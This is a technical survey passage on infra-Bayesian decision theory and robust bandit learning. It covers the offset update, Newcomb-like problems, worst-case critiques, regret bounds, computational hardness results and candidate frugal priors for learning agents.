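Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to show the problem. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In another, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and for simplicity it cannot randomise.

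After tails, saying "tails" is best, because it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent plans to say "tails" after heads too, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The first plan has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer its plan.

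The infra-Bayesian update fixes this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b:

value = λ × (expected reward under μ) + b

λ starts at 1 and b at 0. After an observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability that μ gave to the observation and updates μ as usual. It also adds to b the part of the expected reward that came from the branches it has just ruled out. In the example, λ becomes 0.5 in both environments. The tails branch would have contributed half of 1 in COPY and half of 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so b becomes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

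| After heads, the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads", without offset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "tails", without offset | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "heads", with offset | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails", with offset | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the offsets, the agent gets back exactly the numbers it had when it planned, and it says "tails". A final step rescales all values, without changing their order, so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1.

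A plan's expected reward is the sum of what it earns in the observed branch and what it earns in the other branches. The second part varies between distributions, so it affects which distribution is the worst, and an agent that ignores it may start guarding against the wrong one. A Bayesian can safely ignore it because, with only one distribution, the second part adds the same constant to every remaining choice.

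In return, the agent needs to know what it would have done in the branches that did not happen, and how much it would have valued the results. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, beliefs do not depend on goals. Economists who work with sets of priors face the same inconsistency, and *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) describes another remedy, which is to enlarge the set to its "rectangular hull". In the coin example, this adds environments that behave like COPY after one side and like REVERSE HEADS after the other. Updating each environment separately is then consistent, but the best guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

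### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts whether an agent will take only a closed box or also take a second box containing $1,000. If Omega predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, it has already put $1 million inside. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in them. But against a perfect predictor, agents who take only the closed box get $1 million, while those who take both get $1,000.

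An ordinary environment can't describe this situation, because it responds only to the agent's actions and not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel represent the situation with a credal set that contains both possible predictions, plus a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. Taking one box yields either $1 million or an infinite reward, and taking both yields either $1,000 or an infinite reward. The agent takes one box because its worst case is then $1 million rather than $1,000.

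The agent never sees a wrong prediction, so its experience never contradicts the hypothesis, even though the infinite reward seems contrived. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the result is the same.

The offset also matters in a related problem, counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that it predicts would have paid after heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to gain $499,950. After heads, an agent that discards the tails branch counts only the $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent still has the $500,000 from the tails branch in its offset, so it pays.

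The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the large box full. In the worst case, Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both and leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing tests the prediction. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction would solve the problem, because the agent's choice would then test the prediction. An agent can get a similar effect by adding randomness to its actions. Kosoy told Filan that this works but seems a little hacky.

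### A first implementation

The theory had no working agent for several years, until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one for problems without states, such as bandits, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A credal set contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the program stores a finite list of corners with their scales and offsets. Updating creates no new corners. In each round, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidate policies, follows the best one, and updates.

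If its belief contains only one distribution, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian, as it should. Aryal and colleagues also tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1 and an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. Taking one box is better when the accuracy is above 55%, and the agent switched its choice at that threshold. But it already had complete information about the predictor and the prizes, so it had nothing to learn.

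The most informative test is a bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary uncertainty about which arm was which and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The researchers compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always takes the arm with the highest expected reward, and a Bayesian agent that uses Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random in proportion to its weight, as Kosoy's delegative agent does.

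| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Chance of risk in its prior | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
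| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with a correct one. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to its regret, so this corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent gives up almost all the available gain to avoid a danger present in one world in a hundred.

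In another test, the success rates could change every round within known limits, from 0.3 to 0.7 for one arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm. Each of its classical competitors was certain of one extreme combination of rates, which made them easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

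The agent's regret is still linear. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and has no states, so it cannot represent traps.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always assumes the worst can still make useful decisions. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's introduction questioned this with the example of a gambler who can't rule out that a meteor will come through the ceiling. Kosoy and Appel replied that the meteor usually makes no difference to the choice. Suppose the agent gives 95% weight to a normal game and 5% to a hypothesis in which anything can happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so it lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't change which one is best.

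The reader answered that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, keep their value even if the meteor comes. Appel and Kosoy agreed that an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend much of its time on goodbyes. With an ordinary 5% weight on the meteor, it would do so only if this sacrificed very little in the normal game. Their reply therefore works only if the agent has a reasonable weight to give the meteor, and Knightian uncertainty was meant to avoid the need for such numbers. Kosoy's broader answer is that the agent can learn hypotheses that limit how likely a disaster is, so in the long run it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

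Another criticism is that the worst case is an arbitrary choice. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes how Hurwicz used harmless-looking axioms to derive a strong restriction, that only the best and worst cases can matter. In the earlier choice between a mean of 0.4 to 0.9 and a mean of exactly 0.5, equal weights give the uncertain option a score of 0.65, and it wins whenever the weight on the best case is above 0.2.

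Kosoy responds that Hurwicz's rule is itself a worst-case rule with different hypotheses. For example, mixing the original interval equally with the most favourable distribution, which has a mean of 0.9, gives an interval from 0.65 to 0.9. The worst case in this new interval is 0.65, the same as Hurwicz's score. Kosoy also argues that if the original prior favours simple hypotheses, the new prior does too. A similar argument might cover a much wider range of decision rules and so give the worst-case rule an axiomatic basis, but this is a conjecture.

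Learnability might provide another justification for the worst-case rule. According to Kosoy, rules that add an optimistic score to a worst-case score are not learnable in general. Rules that treat every additional possibility as an improvement may be learnable but are of little interest. It is an open problem whether any other rules are learnable, apart from the worst-case rule and its close relatives. If none are, anyone who wants an agent that can learn would have a reason to accept the worst-case rule.

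### How much do the guarantees add?

David Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023. In its technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

The improvement is real in some cases. Suppose an agent loses 3 for each 1 it observes and 1 for each foolish action. It observes a 1 at every square-free position, meaning one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1, and a 0 elsewhere. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence reliably, so a classical learner that considers only finite-state environments could act foolishly whenever it saw the pattern and still have low regret on its own hypotheses.

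An infra-Bayesian can use the partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0. An adversary bound only by this rule could show a 1 in two thirds of positions, making a sensible agent lose 2 per round. If the agent had the flaw, the adversary could instead show it the square-free pattern, in which about 61% of bits are 1, and make it lose about 2.8 per round. The agent would then have high regret under the partial hypothesis, so an infra-Bayesian learner with low regret cannot have this flaw.

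But the argument depends on a hypothesis close enough to the truth. If the agent's hypotheses are all robust bandits, it can still have the earlier flaw of acting foolishly while the bits alternate. An adversary free to choose every bit would show only 1s, giving the agent a loss of 3 per round. When the bits alternate and the agent acts foolishly, its loss is only 2.5 per round, so the flaw doesn't worsen the worst case and the regret bound doesn't rule it out.

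Matolcsi illustrates this with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove burns, and it assumes the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Such good luck would not happen in the worst case, so none of the agent's hypotheses prepared it for this history, and the regret bound no longer prevents it from touching the stove. Adding the hypothesis that the rest of the world causes an average loss of at most a certain amount per round does not help, because the hypothesis has to specify a period for the average. A fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis class can stop being learnable, because an agent might have to spend half its life touching stoves to test the idea that they then start producing gold.

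The original motivating example also supports the new theory less than it seems to. According to the same companion piece, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor does learn that every even bit is 0, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. They left open what happens if the even bits are only usually 0. The theory's components are not new either. Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, and Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy says the main novelty is in combining these ideas with reinforcement learning, and in consequences such as the treatment of Newcomb's problem.

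Matolcsi doubts that theory can determine which hypotheses are detailed enough to give good guarantees and still small enough for a realistic agent. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a suitable prior exists, and cites the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many tasks as evidence.

Kosoy answers the stove example by saying that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists also looked foolish when they played with dangerous substances. Matolcsi objects that this agent has already burned itself many times, and that a change in the weather should not matter. Kosoy replies that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to. Kosoy also proposes a stricter standard that would rule out the behaviour, but withdraws it after realising that two hypotheses can both be true even though no single policy is optimal for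 both. Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior can never finish learning that the stove always burns, because there might always be some way touching it could help that the agent has not yet tested.

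## How fast and how cheaply a robust learner can learn

Once robust bandits are proved learnable, two practical questions remain: how many rounds the learner needs, and how much computation it needs to choose each action. Three works published between 2024 and 2026 answer the first question for a broad range of problems and the second for a much narrower range.

### The game

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, set out the robust bandit as a game. It has a set of options, a set of outcomes, a reward r(x, y) for getting outcome y from option x, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gives every option x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows all of this. Before the first round, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis h* from the class. Then, in each round:

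1. The learner picks an option x.
2. The adversary, who sees x and remembers all earlier rounds, picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution. The learner sees y and receives r(x, y).

The value of a hypothesis is the best worst-case expected reward of any option under it, and V* is the value of h*. After T rounds,

regret = T × V* − (expected total reward of the learner)

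and a regret bound has to hold whichever hypothesis is true and however the adversary plays.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and the two routes cross the same through road at different junctions. Suppose residents make 600 trips a day, 300 other drivers take the through road and cross both junctions, and each light has a one-minute cycle. The city doesn't know these two totals but can learn them. It cannot predict how the residents will divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A hypothesis therefore fixes the two totals and leaves the division to the adversary.

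A driver who faces a red light for a fraction f of the cycle waits f²/2 minutes on average. If every light is red half the time, the total wait is 150 minutes a day however the residents divide. No other setting guarantees a shorter total wait, so V* is −150.

### What the comparison concedes

Suppose the residents go to the beach every day. The city could favour them slightly at the beach junction and almost never stop the through traffic at the cinema junction. If no light can be shorter than six seconds, this cuts the total wait to about 100 minutes. But with the same settings, the wait would rise to 311 minutes if the residents all switched to the cinema. A learner that keeps every light red half the time still has no regret, because regret is measured only against what the learner could have guaranteed.

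The usual theory of adversarial bandits is more demanding because it compares the learner with the best fixed option in hindsight. When there are very many options, this requires the reward to depend on the option in some regular way. Traffic may not meet this requirement, since drivers may change their route abruptly once a red light exceeds a certain length. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a further obstacle. When each round is an episode with many steps, regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

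The concession is smaller if the hypothesis class is richer, because a learner with low regret has to match the highest value among the true hypotheses. If the city's class includes the hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach, and everyone does, the learner has to get the wait down to about 100 minutes.

### Regret of order √T

If there are only a few options, Exp3, an old algorithm for adversarial bandits, already works. Its regret is roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of options. But the city chooses four durations, a red and a green at each of two junctions. With 100 possible values for each duration, there are 100 million settings, and Exp3's bound guarantees nothing until about 100 million days have passed.

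Kosoy instead makes assumptions about the hypotheses. Each hypothesis may restrict only the average outcome of an option, and must do so through linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 600". These equations must depend linearly on a fixed number of unknowns, but can depend on the option in any continuous way. The reward must change gradually with the outcome and be convex in it, as any linear reward is.

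Under these assumptions, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, even with infinitely many options. The average regret per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It plays the best option of the hypothesis with the highest value until the average outcome can rule out a large part of the set, then repeats with the remaining hypotheses. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if any hypothesis that leads the learner to a bad option also makes clearly wrong predictions about that option.

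The bound contains a factor of about 1/S, where S measures how far the hypotheses are from a degenerate geometric case. For example, suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and each hypothesis uses one linear equation to restrict each option's average outcome to a straight line. The adversary can then choose any average on a chord of the disc, and S is half the length of the shortest chord across all hypotheses and options.

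When the line is nearly tangent to the disc, a learner that knows the line almost exactly can still be badly wrong about what the adversary can do. If the line just touches the disc, the adversary has only one point to choose from, but moving the line inwards by 0.01 gives the adversary a chord 0.28 long. Moving a line that passes through the centre by the same amount shifts the ends of the chord by only 0.00005 along the line.

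The condition is harmless in many natural cases. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The probability of one symptom depends on the treatment, a second symptom is unpredictable, and a third has a fixed probability given the treatment and the other two symptoms. Here S has its best possible value, 1.

The restriction to equations is more serious. Much of what people know about the world takes the form of inequalities, such as "this option's average reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy proved a lower bound for a family of hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to inequalities. If it takes D numbers to describe an option, regret can grow as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101, so no exponent below 1 works for every D. The intervals for average reward in the earlier examples are also inequalities, and they cause no trouble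 there only because the agent has two options.

### Which problems are learnable at all

Appel and Kosoy looked for a test that applies to any class of robust hypotheses. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient formalizes the idea that each action should either earn a good reward or help the learner tell its hypotheses apart.

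Suppose the learner has a current estimate of what each option does, and chooses options at random with probabilities p. Some hypotheses predict almost the same outcomes as the estimate for the options that p favours, so the learner will not soon find out whether they are true. The coefficient measures how much the learner could be losing if one of them is:

coefficient(ε) = the minimum over p, of the maximum over hypotheses within distance ε of the estimate under p, of (value of the hypothesis − reward the estimate predicts for p)

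The theory uses the estimate for which this number is largest. The distance between two predictions runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no outcome in common.

The 40-bit password game becomes a bandit if each option is a complete password and only the right one earns 1. Suppose the estimate is that no password works. However the learner spreads its guesses, there is at least one password that it tries with probability at most one in 1.1 trillion, and the hypothesis that this password is right is almost indistinguishable from the estimate. The coefficient therefore stays at 1 until ε² falls below one in 1.1 trillion. If the terminal also had a button that displayed the password, the learner could tell all the hypotheses apart by pressing it occasionally, and the coefficient would be small.

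Robust hypotheses require a different distance. An estimate of 0.8 does not contradict the hypothesis that an option earns at least 0.7 on average. Appel and Kosoy therefore set the distance to zero whenever the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's credal set. They also replace the sharp cutoff at ε with a gradual one, so that a hypothesis slightly farther than ε from the estimate still counts in part.

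The algorithm produces its estimates by simulating a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. A bettor profits, on average, if its hypothesis is true and the market's prediction lies outside that hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning forever. This limits the market's total error.

A pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market predicts too much reward, is also necessary. This is because a bad prediction can be consistent with a robust hypothesis. If the option earns 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the hypothesis "at least 0.7" never loses credibility, but the learner keeps overrating the option.

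The resulting bound is

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient(ε) + (total overestimate of reward) + 2Tδ

where δ is the chance that the estimates fail, and ε² is the bound on the market's total error divided by T. For example, take a million rounds, 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, and suppose that the coefficient equals ε. The three terms are then about 7,600, 5,400 and 2,000. Together they come to 1.5% of the largest possible reward.

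Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound, but it doesn't match the upper bound. If the coefficient shrinks as the square root of ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T. Together, the bounds still determine when the learner can achieve regret of T^p for some p below 1. Provided it can estimate well enough, it can do so if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power.

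For linear robust bandits with finitely many options and outcomes, the method improves Kosoy's regret bound, which now grows in proportion to the number of unknowns rather than its square. The method also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a credal set for the reward and the next state. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can describe the people around it only with credal sets.

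The robot acts in episodes of H steps and then returns to its starting state. If there are S states, A actions and T episodes, and total reward per episode is suitably bounded, the regret bound is of order H × √(S³AT). With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound guarantees nothing for the first 400,000 episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. After adjusting for how the two bounds scale rewards, the new one is better only after about 40 million episodes.

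### Learning with affordable computation

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem over all the hypotheses in every round, and they give no efficient way to do this. Kosoy's 2024 work also does not consider how much computation is needed. This matters for safety because a guarantee protects people only if developers can run the algorithm it applies to. If that algorithm needs too much computation, they will use a faster one that the guarantee does not cover.

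Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave the first efficient learner for robust bandits with infinitely many options. They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T^p for some fixed p below 1. Requiring only sublinear regret would be too weak, because a learner that needs exponential time could play arbitrarily until T was large enough for its running time to count as polynomial in T.

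In their special case, the options and the outcomes each form a ball, as do all points within a certain distance of a centre. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome y of option x by equations of the form

Cy + Bx + d = 0

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. Kosoy's condition on S still applies.

The simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). It combines each option x and outcome y into one list of numbers, w = (1, x, y). When y is at its average, the equations confine w to a flat subspace through the origin, and the learner has to discover enough of this subspace. Without noise, every outcome that did not fit the directions already seen would reveal a new one, and the learner would soon run out of new directions.

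Real outcomes are noisy, so the learner represents what it knows by an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball and grows long in the directions that the data support. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of n rounds and plays a single option throughout each block:

1. For each option x, list the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid. These are the average outcomes the learner currently considers possible.
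2. If some option has no such outcome, play it. Otherwise, play the option whose worst listed outcome is best.
3. After n rounds, average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid towards it. If not, change nothing.

The second step is optimistic because, apart from a small error due to noise, the learner lists only outcomes its data already support. It therefore tends to overlook some of the adversary's choices and overrate its own options.

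If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, the average outcome was on the list for the option played, so the learner earned at least the score it had given that option, which was the highest score. Since the scores are too low by at most about 1/√n, the block's regret is at most about √n. Over T/n blocks, the regret adds up to at most about T/√n.

If the block enlarges the ellipsoid, the outcome was worse than expected or new, and the regret can be as high as n. Such blocks are rare. Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2. The volume starts out tiny but positive, and it has an upper limit because options and outcomes are bounded. There are therefore at most about q × (4 + 2 log₂ n) enlargements, where q is the length of w.

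Total regret is thus about n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. When options and outcomes each consist of two numbers, q is 5. In a game of a trillion rounds, the learner plays 10,000 blocks of 100 million rounds each, and at most 286 of those blocks enlarge the ellipsoid.

The learner may never discover the whole subspace, and it doesn't need to. If the city's residents always went to the beach, the learner would set the lights for the beach, and waits would be shorter. The first time the residents chose the cinema, the learner would do badly for up to one block and would then take that possibility into account.

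The learner has to find the option with the best worst case, which is often a hard problem. Kosoy and Pathak used duality, a standard technique that rewrites a minimum as a maximum, to turn the whole task into a single maximisation. This maximisation has nine quadratic constraints, however many numbers describe an option or an outcome, and an algorithm Bienstock published in 2016 solves such problems in polynomial time.

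A second algorithm reduces the regret to order √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It considers every outcome but penalizes those far outside the ellipsoid, and it ends a block as soon as the average outcome is surprising enough. A very surprising option then takes up a few rounds rather than n. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes and the T^(2/3) result.

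### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several modest generalisations are NP-hard:

| Options | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear, as above | Yes |
| Simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional version) | Ball | Linear | Yes, with Exp3 on the corners |
| Cube or other shape with flat faces | Ball | Linear | No |
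| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No |
| Ball | Ball | C may depend on the option | No |

Each "no" depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomised ones. In these three cases, finding the best option is hard even for a planner that knows the true hypothesis.

The proof for the cube uses a classic problem called MAX-CUT, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An option gives each point i a number x_i between −1 and 1. The hypothesis fixes one outcome coordinate for each link, equal to a small constant γ times the difference between the numbers at its two ends. The adversary controls one further coordinate s, which is also the reward. Since the outcome has to stay inside a ball of radius 1, the lowest s it can choose is

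s = −√(1 − γ² × the sum over links of (x_i − x_j)²)

This guarantee is highest when the sum is largest. Any single x_i can be moved to either −1 or 1 without lowering the sum, so some best option has every number at one of these extremes. Each link between a point at −1 and a point at 1 then adds 4 to the sum and every other link adds 0, so this best option solves MAX-CUT. For four points linked in a ring, putting opposite points in the same group cuts all four links and guarantees −0.968, while grouping neighbours cuts two and guarantees −0.984. If the options formed a ball, maximising the same sum would be a routine eigenvalue calculation.

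This shows that planning is hard, but an efficient learner would make it easy. A planner that is given the hypothesis can simulate the adversary and run the learner against it for enough rounds. Because the learner's regret is low, the option it plays in a randomly chosen round is probably close to the best.

Learning can still be hard when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, each hypothesis specifies a secret group of k people, and the learner's best option is to name that group. In every round the adversary shows the learner the same network of acquaintances, in which the members of the secret group all know each other. Any group of k mutual acquaintances earns the full reward, but finding one is NP-hard. Unlike in the password game, the learner has all the data it needs after one round and lacks only the computing power to use them.

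The tractable case excludes simplexes and boxes, which arise in some very natural problems. When an outcome is one of a finite list of events, as with the patient's symptoms, the possible distributions form a simplex. The city's light settings form a box. This exclusion does not matter for three symptoms or four durations, because the hardness results concern how the required computation grows with the number of dimensions. They also concern the worst instances, so particular families of problems may still have efficient learners.

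### Longer interactions

The results for robust Markov decision processes allow an action to affect later steps within an episode, but they assume that each episode starts afresh and that there are few enough states to list. Even in this setting, it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Appel and Kosoy know of such an algorithm for the closely related case of two-player games, but it has to observe the opponent's moves. For a robot, those moves would include both people's actions, which it can see, and the distribution that governs the rest of the world, which it can't.

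The comparison with V* is also less suitable for long interactions, because V* does not include what the learner could gain by changing how others behave in later rounds. A trader has no regret if it earns what it could have guaranteed against hostile partners from the start, even if it could have earned more by slowly building trust.

Traps are a further obstacle, because all these algorithms learn about dangers by running into them. They judge each hypothesis by its worst case but choose among hypotheses optimistically. In Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm, an option whose worst outcomes have not yet occurred may look better than it is, and the learner may then play it for an entire block. In a bandit, the learner loses at most n rounds of reward this way, but the robot in the workshop could destroy the building in the first round of the block.

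## Hypotheses rich enough for the world and cheap enough to use

The efficient algorithms for robust bandits use hypotheses made of a few linear equations, which cannot describe a kitchen or a stock exchange. AIXI's hypotheses can describe both, but nobody can compute with them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the missing middle ground a frugal universal prior, and sets four requirements for it:

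1. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, some learning algorithm for this prior has low regret and also runs in polynomial time.

The last requirement is probably stricter than the third, because a learner has to find the true hypothesis as well as plan for it. Nobody has found such a prior. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open question, because proofs about alignment should apply to agents that can run on real hardware.

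### Why programs and lists of states both fail

Programs meet the first two requirements, but they can run for any length of time or never stop. Capping the running time is usually not enough. Giving slow programs less weight, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, is usually not enough either.

If secure ciphers exist, no efficient learner can do well on every sequence that a short, fast program can produce. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into millions of bits that look random. The program that prints them is short and fast, so a simplicity prior over fast programs has to include it. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most a few thousand mistakes on the stream, roughly the number of bits needed to describe the cipher and its key. An efficient learner that did as well would have broken the cipher, because it could predict bits that are meant to be unpredictable without the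 key.

Small Markov decision processes have the opposite problem. Planning and learning are efficient, but both take time that grows with the number of states. A room with 100 objects that can each be in 10 states has 10^100 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Priors over models that list every state also usually lack any form of Occam's razor.

Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to a program's structure. The proposed remedy is compositionality, which means building large descriptions from small parts with a few fixed operations. If the operations are chosen well, a planner can solve the parts separately and combine the solutions.

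### Three candidate languages

The language of compositional polytope-MDPs starts from small Markov decision processes and has two operations. One places processes side by side, without interaction. If the 100 objects are independent, the planner has to consider 100 × 10 = 1,000 states instead of 10^100.

The other operation stacks processes that run at different speeds. For example, a courier chooses the next city once a day and steers the van every second. The slow process depends only on how often the fast one is in each state and takes each action over a long period. The planner can work out which frequencies are achievable and treat them as the slow process's options. This also gives a formal meaning to instrumental goals, since steering well matters only for getting the courier to the right city.

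With suitable reward functions, computing the optimal policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description, so this language meets the third requirement. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves regret bounds for learning in it to future work. The language is still narrow. Parts placed side by side cannot affect each other, so it cannot describe a cup that falls when someone tips the tray. Its basic processes also cannot contain traps.

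String machines are a more general framework based on string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and the wires between them carry information. The framework can represent automata (machines with finitely many states) and Markov decision processes. One version can represent any Turing machine, so it is as powerful as ordinary programs and requires as much computation. Natural restrictions exist, but which of them would leave enough power while keeping the computation needed for planning low is an open question.

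The third candidate, infra-Bayesian logic, describes hypotheses with sentences. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops Kosoy's idea that a sentence stands for a set of probability distributions, much like a credal set. Joining two sentences with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, while joining them with "or" gives the union plus every mixture of the sets' members.

Suppose a lamp is meant to switch between on and off every round, but each round it has an unknown probability, up to 10%, of failing to switch. The logic can express this as "it switches with probability 0.9 or it switches with probability 1", where "or" also allows every probability in between. If the lamp starts on, the probability that it is on is between 0.81 and 1 after two rounds, and between 0 and 0.271 after three.

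Some familiar laws fail in infra-Bayesian logic. For example, the sentence "the chance of heads is 0.5, and it is 0.3 or 0.7" is a contradiction in ordinary logic. In infra-Bayesian logic, "0.3 or 0.7" includes every value from 0.3 to 0.7, so the sentence is consistent and means that the coin is fair.

The full version of the logic is higher-order, which means its statements can be about other statements. It still lacks a working semantics, a precise account of what every sentence means. The intended semantics requires each operation to be continuous, so that a small change in its inputs makes only a small change in its output, but "and" is not continuous. "The ball is exactly at point x" and "the ball is exactly at point y" contradict each other if x and y differ even slightly, but agree if x and y are the same point. Moving y the last tiny distance to x therefore changes the combined statement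 abruptly from a contradiction to a statement that can be true.

A first-order version, which does not allow statements about statements, works on finite sets and covers all the examples in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*. The higher-order version cannot use only finite sets, because even a single coin's probability of heads can take infinitely many values. Several other choices of mathematical space also failed, and it is unclear whether the obstacle is technical or more fundamental.

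With a working logic, the weight of a hypothesis could depend on the length of its shortest description, which would give an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI. That would satisfy Occam's razor, but it would not by itself make planning computationally efficient.

### Predicting repetitive sequences

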